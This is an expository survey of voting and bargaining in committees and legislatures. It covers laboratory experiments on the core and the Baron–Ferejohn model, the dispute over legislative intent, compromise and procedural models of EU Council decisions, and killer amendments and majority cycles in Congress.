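Every trade benefits the two members who make it, but all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. No member can avoid this loss by refusing to trade. If A refuses and B and C still trade, A loses 8 instead of 2.

Critics replied that the result depends on the numbers. If the third member loses 2 on each project instead of 4, all three trades together leave every member 2 better off. The paradox therefore proves that trading can hurt everyone, but doesn't show how often it does.

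They also objected that Riker and Brams's members are short-sighted, because each pair considers only its own deal. A and B could instead vote together on all six projects, passing their own two and rejecting the other four. They would gain 3 each instead of losing 2. Or all three members could agree to reject everything. Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey formalized this objection in 2019. They proved that trading cannot end at an outcome if another is better for everyone, provided that groups of any size can trade votes and members give up traded votes permanently.

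This answers Riker and Brams only for committees that can enforce large agreements. If the three members only promise one another not to trade, A and B can still gain 3 each by breaking the promise. C would then lose 8, so C has good reason to make a deal with A or B first.

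## What laboratory committees do

In a real legislature, it is hard to check whether members settle on the core or let an agenda setter take most of the gains, because nobody can observe exactly what each member wants. Experimenters therefore create the preferences themselves, by giving each volunteer a schedule of what he or she will earn from every decision the committee could make. They then watch what the committee decides.

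*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Volunteers must value the reward and have no other reason to care which option wins. Early experimenters therefore banned side payments and kept each member's payoff schedule secret from the others.

### Decisions near the core

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked committees of five to choose a point on a grid, and paid each member more the closer the chosen point was to that member's ideal point. Each meeting started from a point near the edge that suited nobody. Members could propose a different point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to stop.

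In one series the five members' ideal points were (30, 52), (62, 109), (25, 72), (165, 32) and (39, 68). The last of these is the core. It lies on the line between the first two points and on the line between the next two. Any move away from it takes the fifth member and at least one member of each pair further from their ideals, so at most two of the five can favour the move.

Fiorina and Plott compared the decisions with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory, and the core predicted best. According to Kormendi and Plott, the average decision was 4.8 units from the core when payments were high, but more than 20 units away when they were low. For comparison, the most distant member's ideal point was 131 units from the core. With high payments, an outsider could therefore have predicted the decision fairly well from the preferences of one member,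 whose ideal point was (39, 68).

In another series, Fiorina and Plott moved that member's ideal point slightly, which left the core empty. By McKelvey's theorem, a chain of majority votes could now lead anywhere on the grid. Yet the decisions fell in the middle and were only a little more scattered than before. A small shift creates only a small yolk, so majorities should still keep policy near the centre, which made the experiment a mild test of what happens without a core.

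Kormendi and Plott repeated the first series with business students and rewarded them with points towards a course grade. They ranked each student against students with the same schedule on other committees, so nobody lost marks by helping a member of their own committee. Seven committees ended an average of 2.2 units from the core, which suggests that the earlier result did not depend on cash.

The experimenters then gave one member, the "convener", the sole right to propose amendments. When the convener was the member whose ideal point was (165, 32), eight committees ended on average about 50 units from the old core, in the convener's direction. The members' preferences had not changed, so a model based on preferences alone would not have predicted this shift. In theory, the convener could have done much better. The fallback, (−200, −200), was terrible for everyone, so a single take-it-or-leave-it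 offer of the convener's ideal point should have passed. But the convener could not close the discussion alone, so the others could hold out.

### When committees miss the core

In *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, McKelvey and Ordeshook found the core much less reliable when committees chose from a list of options instead of a grid. In one game, five members decided which of five bills to pass. Members received nothing from a bill that failed and the following payoffs from one that passed.

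| Bill | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 4 | −8 | −5 |
| B | −2 | 10 | −8 | 4 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| D | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 | −10 |
| E | 5 | −4 | 8 | 8 | −4 |

The core is to pass C and E and reject the rest, and sincere voting on each bill would produce the same result. But members 1 and 2 can trade votes. If member 2 supports A and member 1 supports B, both bills pass. They gain 8 each, while the other three members lose 4, 4 and 10.

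Across several versions of this game, only 19 of 42 committees (45 per cent) chose the core. Changing the payoffs to remove that trade helped only slightly. McKelvey and Ordeshook then turned the combinations of bills into a list of 26 lettered options, so that a committee had to choose a complete package. All seven committees that played this version chose the core. Members' preferences were the same, but they could no longer make side deals on two bills at a time.

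Packages did not always solve the problem. In a second game, with 14 options, option A was the Condorcet winner, but only 18 of 30 committees chose it. Seven of the other 12 chose option E, which members 1, 2 and 3 ranked second or third. Only two options could beat E, and both needed the votes of members 3, 4 and 5. Member 4 disliked A almost as much as E, so this majority was hard to find. Committees chose A less often when members could see one another's rankings (43 per cent of trials) than when they could not (75 per cent).

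### Committees that meet repeatedly

Each of these committees made one decision and then dissolved, so the experiments could not show whether a group would stay at the core. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of ideal points and had each committee decide many times. Decisions drifted away from the core as the experiment went on. As in Fiorina and Plott's 1978 experiments, whether a core existed made no noticeable difference.

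A follow-up in Cologne tested Riker's claim that policy swings widely when the core is empty, and more widely when members disagree sharply. Forty-eight committees of five made 20 decisions each. Each decision became the fallback for the next, and the computer picked a member at random to make each proposal. The table shows how far policy moved, on average, from one decision to the next.

| | Core exists | Core is empty |
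|---|---|---|
| Ideal points close together | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Ideal points far apart | 24.9 | 27.5 |

The stability of policy depended far more on how far apart members' ideal points were than on whether a core existed. When the ideal points were close together, an empty core made policy slightly less stable, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. When they were far apart, there was no clear difference. Even where a core existed, committees chose it exactly in only 15 per cent of decisions when the ideal points were close and 23 per cent when they were far apart. Of the 15 committees that reached the core at least once, 12 later left it.

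No majority gains money by leaving the core, so some members must have voted for something other than money. In a quarter of decisions, the agenda setter proposed a point that paid the setter less than the fallback did. Proposals were also more likely to pass if they raised the lowest payment in the group. The members in Cologne could see everyone's payments, whereas the early experimenters had kept them secret. Members cannot try to even out earnings they cannot see, so secrecy may explain part of the core's early success. McKelvey and Ordeshook's results on information also suggest this, although they did not think fairness explained their committees' failures.

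An empty core had a clearer effect when it came from the voting rules rather than members' preferences. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000), in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, ran 40 committees of six, all with the same six ideal points. Ten committees used simple majority rule, which left the core empty. The other 30 had two chambers of three members and could change policy only with a majority in each. In two of the three ways of assigning members to chambers, this created a core, because a pair of members in the same chamber could block changes they could not have stopped under simple majority rule.

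Decisions varied significantly less when there was a core, and they clustered around it. The core's location differed between the two assignments, and the decisions moved with it. Members also earned more when their position made them pivotal. The same six people's preferences therefore led to different policies depending on who sat with whom, so a utility function fitted to one arrangement would have mispredicted decisions under the other.

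### Dividing money

Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that three patient members with 12 points to divide will split them 8–4–0. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on this model up to 2018. As the model predicts, proposers most often formed minimal coalitions, with just enough members to pass the proposal. They also claimed more than their partners, and most groups agreed at once. But when Baranski and Morton's working paper (2020) formally tested the predicted size of the proposer's share, it found little support for the theory.

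Voting is probably not the main reason laboratory committees depart from the bargaining model. Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes a study by Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa in which about 90 per cent of votes followed the model's rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as the voter could expect from another round.

Fear of retaliation may lead proposers to ask for less. Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal failed, other members retaliated against the person who had made it and those who had supported it. Such retaliation makes behaviour depend on earlier rounds, which Baron and Ferejohn's prediction rules out.

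Letting members talk brings the results closer to the theory. When members of five-person committees could send private messages before the proposal, those hoping for a place in the coalition named the lowest share they would accept. They undercut one another, and proposers kept significantly more. In another experiment with five-person committees, also described in Agranov's survey, an open rule, which allows amendments, reduced proposers' shares, as the theory predicts, and led to larger coalitions and considerable delay.

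### Why proposers ask for less

Agranov and colleagues designed an experiment to find out why proposers get less than predicted. They recruited 267 students at Caltech and UC Irvine and put them in committees of three that divided a prize by majority vote. Students played each game 15 or 20 times with changing partners, and those who played the one-round game also played the two-round game. The researchers analysed only the second half of each set of games, when everyone had some experience.

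The games lasted one, two or three rounds, but the researchers chose the fallbacks so that all three versions should lead to nearly the same result. In the three-round game, everyone gets nothing if all the proposals fail, and members learn one round ahead who will propose next. The last proposer can take the whole prize, and so can the first, by the same backward reasoning as with Alice, Bob and Carol.

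The two-round game replaces the third round with roughly the result that correct backward reasoning predicts for it. If both proposals fail, the two proposers get 5 per cent each and the third member gets 90 per cent. The one-round game does the same for the second round. If the only proposal fails, the proposer and one other member get 5 per cent each, and the member who would have proposed next gets 90 per cent. A member who reasons backwards correctly should see almost no difference between the games.

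The table shows the first proposer's average share when the committee accepted the first offer. It also shows the share that would have earned the proposer the most, given how the other students voted.

| Rounds | Predicted share | Caltech: actual | Caltech: best | Irvine: actual | Irvine: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 69% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 53% | 43% | 51% |

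In the one-round game, students tried to exploit weak partners. At Caltech, 86 per cent of proposals were for minimal coalitions, and all of these went to the member with the 5 per cent fallback. At Irvine, the figures were 68 and 99 per cent.

The two-round game is harder. The weak partner is the member with the 90 per cent fallback, because the second proposer will leave that member out. Nearly two thirds of the minimal coalitions that Irvine students proposed in this game included the wrong partner, compared with 12 per cent at Caltech. In the three-round game, many students at both universities stopped trying to exploit anyone. In the one-round game, 15 per cent of offers at Caltech and 14 per cent at Irvine divided the prize equally within the coalition. In the three-round game, when different members made the first two proposals, the proportions were 60 per cent at Caltech and 83 per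 cent at Irvine.

A preference for fairness alone does not explain this, because it should also affect votes in short games. Agranov and colleagues found that, after controlling for a voter's own share, the inequality of a proposal had no detectable effect on the vote in one-round games. In three-round games where the two potential partners differed in strength, voters at both universities were less likely to support unequal proposals. Voters in these games also had trouble telling whether their own position was strong or weak.

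Agranov and colleagues explain the pattern by uncertainty about how other people reason. Suppose a proposer has no idea what a partner will accept, and thinks every minimum share is equally likely. The chance that the partner accepts a share y is then proportional to y. If the proposer expects a share d after a refusal, the best offer maximises

(1 − y − d) × y

which gives y = (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a refusal should offer half the prize, and one who expects 20 per cent should offer 40 per cent. Even a completely selfish proposer may therefore offer an equal split, as a hedge. The "best" columns in the table support this explanation, since equal division within a minimal coalition was close to the most profitable offer in the three-round games.

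In the uncertainty model, the proposer does best by leaving one member out, but at Irvine 39 per cent of the first offers that passed in the three-round game with advance notice gave all three members equal shares. Agranov and colleagues point out that uncertainty reduces what the proposer gives up by including everyone. If both offers would be certain to pass, an equal split with one partner is worth 0.5 to the proposer and an equal three-way split is worth 0.33. If the minimum share each partner will accept could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected values are 0.25 and 0.185, so even a mild liking for fairness could lead the proposer to choose the three-way split.

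Differences in fallbacks are another possible explanation. Fallbacks were zero for everyone in the three-round games but very unequal in the shorter ones, and an equal split may seem more natural when everyone starts from the same position. This cannot explain the drop between one round and two, because the fallback shares were 5, 5 and 90 per cent in both games.

Irvine students also played a short, three-round version of the game with the 8–4–0 prediction. Nobody knew who would propose next. Only 36 per cent of first offers were for minimal coalitions, and the first proposer's share averaged 41 per cent, or about 5 points out of 12. When players knew the next proposer in advance, that share rose only to 43 per cent, whereas in theory it should have risen from two thirds to the whole prize.

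### When everyone must agree

If three patient members must agree unanimously, Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts a split of 4–4–4 and no more delay than under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* found that members did include everyone under unanimity, but took longer to agree. One reason is that a proposer needs two partners to accept under unanimity and only one under majority rule. If each partner refuses one offer in five, proposals fail 36 per cent of the time under unanimity and 20 per cent under majority rule. But individuals were also more likely to refuse an offer under unanimity, which the need for an extra vote does not explain. Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) compared committees of three and seven, and found more delay under unanimity at both sizes and more failed proposals in the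 larger groups under both rules.

Buchanan and Tullock argued in 1962 that a group should weigh these delays against the harm a majority can do to those it outvotes. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. Groups tended to require fewer votes when agreement was costly to reach and being outvoted did little harm, and those that required fewer votes earned more.

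Unanimity does better than majority rule when the group would gain by waiting. Suppose three members can divide 12 points now or wait for a final round with 15, from which each expects 5. Under majority rule, the proposer can give one partner 5, keep 7 and settle now, and the committee loses 3 points. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give both of the others 5 and keep only 2, so the proposer prefers to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) tested predictions of this kind in the laboratory, and the results supported the theory, both where it predicts that unanimity is more efficient and where it predicts no difference.

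Requiring more votes can also protect spending that benefits everyone. Agranov's survey describes an experiment in which five-person committees divided a budget between a lasting public good and private payments. Committees invested more in the public good when a proposal needed more votes to pass.

When members can talk, those under majority rule mostly send private messages about the share they would accept. Under unanimity rule they mostly talk in public, often about fairness, and this leads to more equal shares and much less delay. Agreement was therefore slow in Miller and Vanberg's experiments partly because members could not talk, a restriction few real committees have.

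Unanimity also changes how people use private information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument implies that some jurors will vote to convict against their own evidence. Suppose each juror's evidence points to the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. The theory predicts that jurors whose evidence points to innocence will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in a jury of three and 65 per cent in a jury of six.

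In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put groups of two sizes in a situation equivalent to a jury's. They compared majority rule with unanimity, each with and without deliberation. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, reports that strategic voting is generally less common than predicted. An analyst who counts all guilty votes as honest opinions will therefore overestimate how many jurors think the defendant is guilty, while one who applies the theory in full may underestimate that number.

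### Small stakes, strangers and assigned preferences

Experiments can isolate the effect of a rule in a way that records of real institutions cannot. Bottom and colleagues note that if countries with two chambers had more stable policies, a third factor, such as a legalistic culture, might explain both. Their laboratory experiment avoided this problem by changing only the chambers.

It is less clear how far the size of an effect carries over to legislatures. Decisions in the Fiorina–Plott experiments were much further from the core when stakes were low, and members in Cologne earned only about 16 euros for 95 minutes. Helping the worst-off member costs little at such stakes, so these experiments may exaggerate how much legislators would sacrifice for fairness. Caltech students exploited weak partners more successfully than Irvine students did, and professional politicians, with their greater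 experience, might do better still. But real negotiations are far more complicated than three rounds among three people, and complexity reduced exploitation at both universities.

Most of these volunteers were strangers who would not deal with one another again. Agranov's survey covers some experiments with standing committees, whose members behave differently. Proposers who could stay in office with majority support held power for long stretches and kept the same partners, but when the proposer changed at random each time, most committees shared equally among all members. If members ignored the past, as Baron and Ferejohn assume, the two rules would be expected to produce the same results.

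A payment schedule also stays fixed during a debate, whereas a legislator's preferences may change after hearing an argument. The schedule does not fully control what a volunteer wants, either. The experimenters in Cologne calculated the core from money alone. If members also cared about equal payments, their actual preferences may have had a different core or none, and some committees that seemed to abandon the core may have been voting for what they preferred.

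## What the records of legislatures show

Experimenters know what each member of a laboratory committee wants because they set the members' payments. A judge applying an unclear statute doesn't know what each legislator wanted, and often asks instead what the legislature as a whole intended. American lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether that question has an answer.

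### Whether Congress can intend anything

*Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) gives an example of why judges ask about intent. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end certain military operations within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, so on a literal reading the president would never have to stop. Nobody reads the law that way, because everyone understands that Congress was trying to limit the president.

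In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and that "legislative intent" is therefore a contradiction in terms. Legislators support a bill for different reasons, and Arrow's theorem rules out any general way of combining their preferences into one consistent ranking. In a majority cycle, some majority would have preferred a different text, and the one that passed did so partly because of the order of voting.

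Doerfler agrees that Congress has almost no intentions of its own, but explains it differently. A group can share an intention without adding up its members' attitudes. If a company's employees leave legal strategy to its general counsel, and the counsel decides to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle, even if most employees have never heard of the suit. Members of Congress have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative. They also have no procedure for reconciling what a committee meant by its draft with what other members meant by later amendments. They share only the intention to enact the text. Doerfler therefore recommends treating intent as a useful fiction and asking what a single author of the same words would have meant.

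*Legislative Intent*, which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast published under the joint pen name McNollgast (1994), offers judges a way to interpret a statute by comparing it to a contract. The parties to a contract want different things but still reach an agreement, and a court can ask what the people whose consent was necessary thought they were agreeing to. Speeches are often poor evidence of this because they carry no consequences for the speaker. A committee's majority report is better evidence, since colleagues can punish a committee that misdescribes the deal. By this standard, McNollgast concluded that a court had good grounds for its reading of the National Environmental Policy Act in 1971, but that another court relied on statements without such consequences when it interpreted the Clean Air Act a year later.

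Feinstein (2024), in *Congress Is an It*, uses nine decades of congressional data and case studies of bills from different eras to argue that Shepsle's slogan suited earlier periods but is now out of date. In the modern Congress, the majority party has members with orthodox party views write committee reports and similar documents, and it bypasses those members when it prefers another route for a bill. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the winning coalition wanted. Feinstein advises judges to check how Congress was organised when it passed the law in question.

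Feinstein's "it" is the majority party, and only while its members agree, which is the usual condition for treating any group as one agent. The argument also partly answers Doerfler, because a party that picks its own drafters delegates something to them. But a party that chooses drafters who usually agree with it has not promised to accept whatever they meant, so it may still have no intention on a point it never discussed.

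### Scoring decisions in the European Union

Research on the European Union, unlike the legal dispute, provides a number for how badly the single-agent model predicts. A large team of political scientists recorded what each participant wanted and compared the eventual decisions with the predictions of rival models. The team published its main results in the 2006 book *The European Union Decides*.

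The data cover 66 laws that the European Commission proposed and the Council of Ministers discussed in 1999 and 2000, on subjects such as health warnings on tobacco and grants for student exchanges. The Council consisted of ministers from the fifteen member states at the time. Depending on the subject, it decided either unanimously or by a qualified majority of about five sevenths of the votes. Larger countries had more votes. Some laws needed the European Parliament's consent, but on others it could only give an opinion.

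The researchers interviewed more than a hundred experts, mostly officials who had followed the negotiations closely. Each expert first named the controversial issues in a proposal, then placed every government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue, with the two most extreme positions at the ends. There were 162 issues with known outcomes. Only 20 of them involved quantities, such as sums of money, that could be used directly to set the scale. On 109 the options had a natural order, but the expert had to judge the distances between them, and on 33 there were only two positions.

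The experts also scored salience, or how much each participant cared about an issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Arregui explains that a score of 50 meant a participant would try to persuade the others with arguments but would not use power politics.

The researchers usually measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's score is the share of all possible orders in which its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three members have 3, 2 and 1 votes and a decision needs 4, the first member does this in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the second member has no more power than the third despite having twice as many votes. Arregui also tried the experts' estimates of power, which were much higher for the Commission and the Parliament than the index scores were. These estimates made the predictions worse.

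The "compromise model" combines the three scores into a weighted average. Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, write it as

O = Σ cᵢsᵢxᵢ / Σ cᵢsᵢ

where O is the predicted outcome and xᵢ, sᵢ and cᵢ are member i's position, salience and power. Here is an invented example with three members.

| Member | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
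|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The prediction is (0 + 2,000 + 10,000)/250 = 48.

Models of formal procedure use the same positions but also specify who may propose, who must consent and what the fallback is if no proposal passes. Suppose the fallback is 0, C makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and B's support is enough to pass it. B is as far from 80 as from 0, so C proposes 80 and B accepts. If everyone must consent, A blocks any change and the outcome is 0. If the real decision is 60, the compromise model is off by 12 points and the two procedural predictions are off by 20 and 60. A model's overall score is its average error across all the issues.

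### Why compromise predicted better than procedure

Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report in *Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter, that pure bargaining models predicted best and pure procedural models worst. Among the models that mixed the two, those with more procedure did worse. Dijkstra and colleagues report an average error of 23.7 points for the compromise model on 148 of the issues. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.24 for one of the main procedural models, although that model covered fewer issues.

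The concluding chapter attributes this mainly to a norm of consensus. Governments try to reach decisions that everyone can accept, even when the rules would let them outvote a minority. They have good reason to do so because they meet repeatedly and their alliances keep changing. A single dimension accounts for only a third of the variation in their positions, so a government in the majority on one law may need the minority's help on the next. When Cyprus held out against an agreement on membership talks with Turkey in 2004, the French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told the Cypriot president that this was "not the way we do business in the EU".

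Most of the work is also done before ministers vote. König and Proksch (2006), in *Exchanging and voting in the Council*, report that the Council met 76 times in 2004, while the working groups of national officials who prepare its decisions met 3,971 times. They cite an estimate that these groups settle about 70 per cent of the items on the Council's agenda.

There is a mathematical reason as well, which connects the compromise model with the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose that failing to agree would cost every member a large amount D, while an outcome O costs member i only sᵢ(O − xᵢ)². The member's gain from an agreement is then D − sᵢ(O − xᵢ)². The version of the Nash solution for members with unequal power maximises the product of these gains after raising each one to the exponent cᵢ. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and when D is large this sum is close to a constant minus

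Σ cᵢsᵢ(O − xᵢ)² / D

The value of O that makes this penalty smallest is the weighted average. Bargainers who dread failure should therefore end up near it.

The same formula describes a single agent who dislikes being far from any member's position, especially when that member is powerful or cares a great deal. The most successful model of the Union's legislature therefore has the form of a single-agent model. But its utility function differs from issue to issue because salience changes, and its predictions are not very accurate. For comparison, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average if outcomes were spread evenly along the scale.

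In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) argues that the model fails this kind of test. The model's typical error ranges from 17 to 27 points depending on the voting rule and procedure, and a simple average of everyone's positions, which ignores power and salience, predicts just as well. Golub also points out that governments with more votes are no better at getting what they want than governments with fewer, and in some studies are worse. Finland, for instance, did better than France, Germany or Italy. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which votes are a source of power, though it fits the idea that governments seldom use their votes against one another.

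### Average errors and exact predictions

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on the scoring method. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, compares several versions of the Nash solution on the same 66 laws, with the median position as a benchmark.

| Model | Average error | Exactly right | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 33% | 39% |
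| Nash solution, equal power | 21.0 | 20% | 43% |
| Nash, adjusted for pressure from national parliaments | 22.9 | 18% | 39% |
| Nash, weighted by voting power | 25.5 | 36% | 46% |
| Nash, adjusted for salience | 19.5 | 19% | 45% |

The version that includes salience has the smallest average error, but the version based on voting power is exactly right almost twice as often. The voting-power version tends to fail on issues that split the governments into two opposed camps, where the decision may go either way. A model that always predicts something in the middle can't be exactly right or badly wrong on such issues, so the average error favours it. Votes may therefore matter more than the ranking by average error suggests.

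The results for salience are just as hard to interpret. In the compromise model, a government that cares more about an issue pulls the outcome closer to its own position. Schneider and colleagues concluded the opposite, that caring more makes a government weaker, as impatience does in bargaining theory. Both models have errors of around 20 points. The data do show that outcomes usually fall somewhere between the governments' positions, but if two models with opposite accounts of salience do about equally well, the data are not precise enough to identify how the bargaining works.

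### How bad would it be to fail?

Procedural models take the fallback as an input, and a mistake about it can ruin their predictions. König and Proksch illustrate this with a honey law the Union adopted in 2001. Governments disagreed about how much power the Commission should have to update the rules, and about whether labels should name the honey's region, its country or neither. Britain preferred the existing law on both questions. A procedural model with the Commission as agenda setter predicted change in the right direction, but procedural predictions generally stay too close to the status quo.

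König and Proksch suggest that governments use the result of the Commission's likely offer as their fallback, then trade concessions to improve on it. One government gives way on labels, for example, and another on the Commission's powers. For the honey law, this second model predicts a result close to the real decision, and every government prefers that result to the first model's prediction. But the test covers only one law and leaves out a third issue, the labelling of low-quality "baker's honey", which König and Proksch think may have served as a side payment.

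Negotiations over the euro area's budget rules provide a broader test. If governments could not agree on a clause, the legal fallback was usually the existing rule, which they could easily accept. But the failure of a whole reform would have been very damaging. In 1997 it would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and during the debt crisis it would have delayed bailouts and might have broken up the currency. The table shows average errors for 35 issues in reforms between 1997 and 2013, first with the existing rule as the fallback and then assuming that every government found the failure of the reform unacceptable.

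| Model | Fallback is the existing rule | Failure is very costly |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Nash solution | 47.9 | 20.7 |
| Compromise (uses no fallback) | 18.5 | 18.5 |

In the second version of the procedural model, governments cannot credibly threaten to keep the old rule, so the Commission gets the option it likes best among those between the governments' positions. On average, this version does almost as well as the compromise model. It comes closer to the actual outcome on 18 issues, compared with 11 for the compromise model and six ties, but the procedural model's errors are larger. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, also found that pressure from financial markets weakened the debtor countries at the height of the crisis, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from failing to agree.

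The poor record of procedural models may therefore come partly from a bad measure of the fallback. Errors in measuring positions could have a similar effect. In the example with A, B and C, suppose an expert puts B at 35 instead of 40. The compromise prediction falls by 1 point, from 48 to 47, because B's position is only one of the three it combines. The procedural prediction under majority rule falls by 10, from 80 to 70, because it depends on what B will accept.

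In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin tested how much errors in measured positions matter. He simulated data in which an agenda setter determined every outcome, added random errors to the positions, and checked whether a standard statistical test would give more weight to the agenda-setter model or to the Nash solution. With a typical error of 2 points on the 100-point scale, the test always favoured the agenda-setter model. With an error of 4 points it did so in 77 per cent of simulations, and with 8 points in fewer than 2 per cent.

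This objection is serious because eight points is a modest error for an official judging the distance between two policies. But *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013) presented simulations in which the governments' positions were spread more as they are in the real data. In these simulations, the procedural model still performed best whenever it was the true model, even with large errors. The dispute is about which simulated data resemble the Union's, and more accurate measurements would do more to settle it than further simulations.

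### The Powell amendment

The US Congress has published its members' votes since 1789, but a vote is weaker evidence of what a member wanted than an expert's account is. The best-known dispute about strategic voting in Congress shows why.

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House passed the amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. William Riker argued that this was a "killer amendment", one that defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed. Nearly a hundred members, most of them Republicans, voted for the amendment and then against the bill. In Riker's view, many of them cared little about segregation but opposed federal spending on schools, and they knew that southern Democrats would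 abandon the bill if it threatened segregation.

If he was right, majority preferences formed a cycle, in which one majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no bill to the amended one.

The votes cannot confirm this, because an opponent of federal aid would have cast the same two votes whether they disliked segregation or were indifferent to it.

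| Ranking, from best to worst | Vote on the amendment | Vote on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| No bill, amended bill, original bill | Yes, sincerely | No |
| No bill, original bill, amended bill | Yes, strategically | No |

The House also never voted on the original bill against no bill, which would have shown whether the amendment made any difference. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers challenged Riker's account in 1990, as did John Gilmour in a 2001 article subtitled "An Obituary". They argued that the original bill probably lacked a majority too. If so, the amendment did not cause the bill's defeat, there was no cycle, and having no bill was the Condorcet winner.

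If Riker was right, the bill's supporters could have saved it by voting strategically themselves and rejecting the amendment. Arthur Denzau, Riker and Shepsle suggested in 1985 that northern Democrats did not do this because they would have had to explain to their constituents why they voted to fund segregated schools. Most voting theory leaves out this complication, that legislators vote in public and a vote can therefore be a message to constituents as well as a means to an outcome.

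*Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis* (Clinton and Meirowitz 2003) uses the Powell amendment to demonstrate a more careful test for strategic voting. Statistical methods for locating legislators on a left–right scale usually treat each vote as a separate choice between two policies, with independent random errors. Strategic voters would treat the first vote, on the amendment, as a choice between the final results it leads to. If they expected the amended bill to fail, a vote for the amendment was in effect a vote for no bill, so the two should occupy the same point on the scale. The paper proposes estimating the members' positions with and without that restriction and comparing how well each version fits the votes.

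The usual practice is to estimate the positions first and then use them to study strategic voting or party pressure. Clinton and Meirowitz object that the first step already assumes that neither occurs. They acknowledge that their own method takes more work, because researchers must translate each agenda and theory into restrictions on the estimates instead of using a ready-made procedure. Methods that work well for laboratory games are unlikely to help, since they need many repetitions of the same game and a legislature goes through each agenda only once.

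A clearer case of a killer amendment dates from 1872, when the Senate was considering a bill to restore political rights to former Confederates. The vice-president broke a tie to add Charles Sumner's civil rights measure, and the bill then fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Three months later, Congress passed an amnesty without the measure. That vote allows a comparison that is missing for the Powell amendment, although some senators may have changed their minds in the meantime.

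Killer amendments rarely defeat bills. John Wilkerson examined 76 suspected killer amendments from the Congresses of 1993 to 1996 and found that they seldom, if ever, caused a bill to fail. Charles Finocchiaro and Jeffery Jenkins searched the House's records from 1953 to 2004 and also found very few plausible examples. Legislators may still try the tactic, but a bill's supporters can usually recognize a killer amendment and vote it down, or change the bill so that the amendment no longer does any harm.

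### How often majorities cycle

If every strict ranking of three options were equally likely, a committee of three would have a majority cycle 5.6 per cent of the time, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. For a very large group, the figure is 8.8 per cent. With ten options, a large group would have no Condorcet winner about half the time.

Real preferences are not random, and cycles seem to be less common than this. Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the published evidence in 2014 and counted 25 cycles in 265 elections of all sizes, or 9.4 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if they find a cycle in it. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann avoided this problem by taking every set of three candidates from a collection of ranked ballots, and found cycles in 0.7 per cent of 883 contests.

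The frequency of cycles depends a good deal on the number of voters. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17 per cent of its polls with at least 10 voters but in only 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100. The best estimate for a large electorate is therefore around 1 or 2 per cent, while the rate for a small committee may be several times higher.

No comparable figure exists for legislatures, because their members do not submit rankings. Even a chamber with hundreds of members can cycle as easily as a committee of three if it consists of three disciplined parties, none of which has a majority. Riker described several cycles in the history of Congress. Gerry Mackie reexamined these and other published cases in 2003 and concluded that almost all were mistaken.

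Indirect evidence also suggests that cycles are uncommon in Congress. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single left–right line correctly classifies more than 80 per cent of individual votes in most periods. If members' preferences really lie along one line, Black's theorem rules out cycles. But party leaders can produce the same pattern by pressing their members to vote together, or by blocking votes on issues that divide the party.

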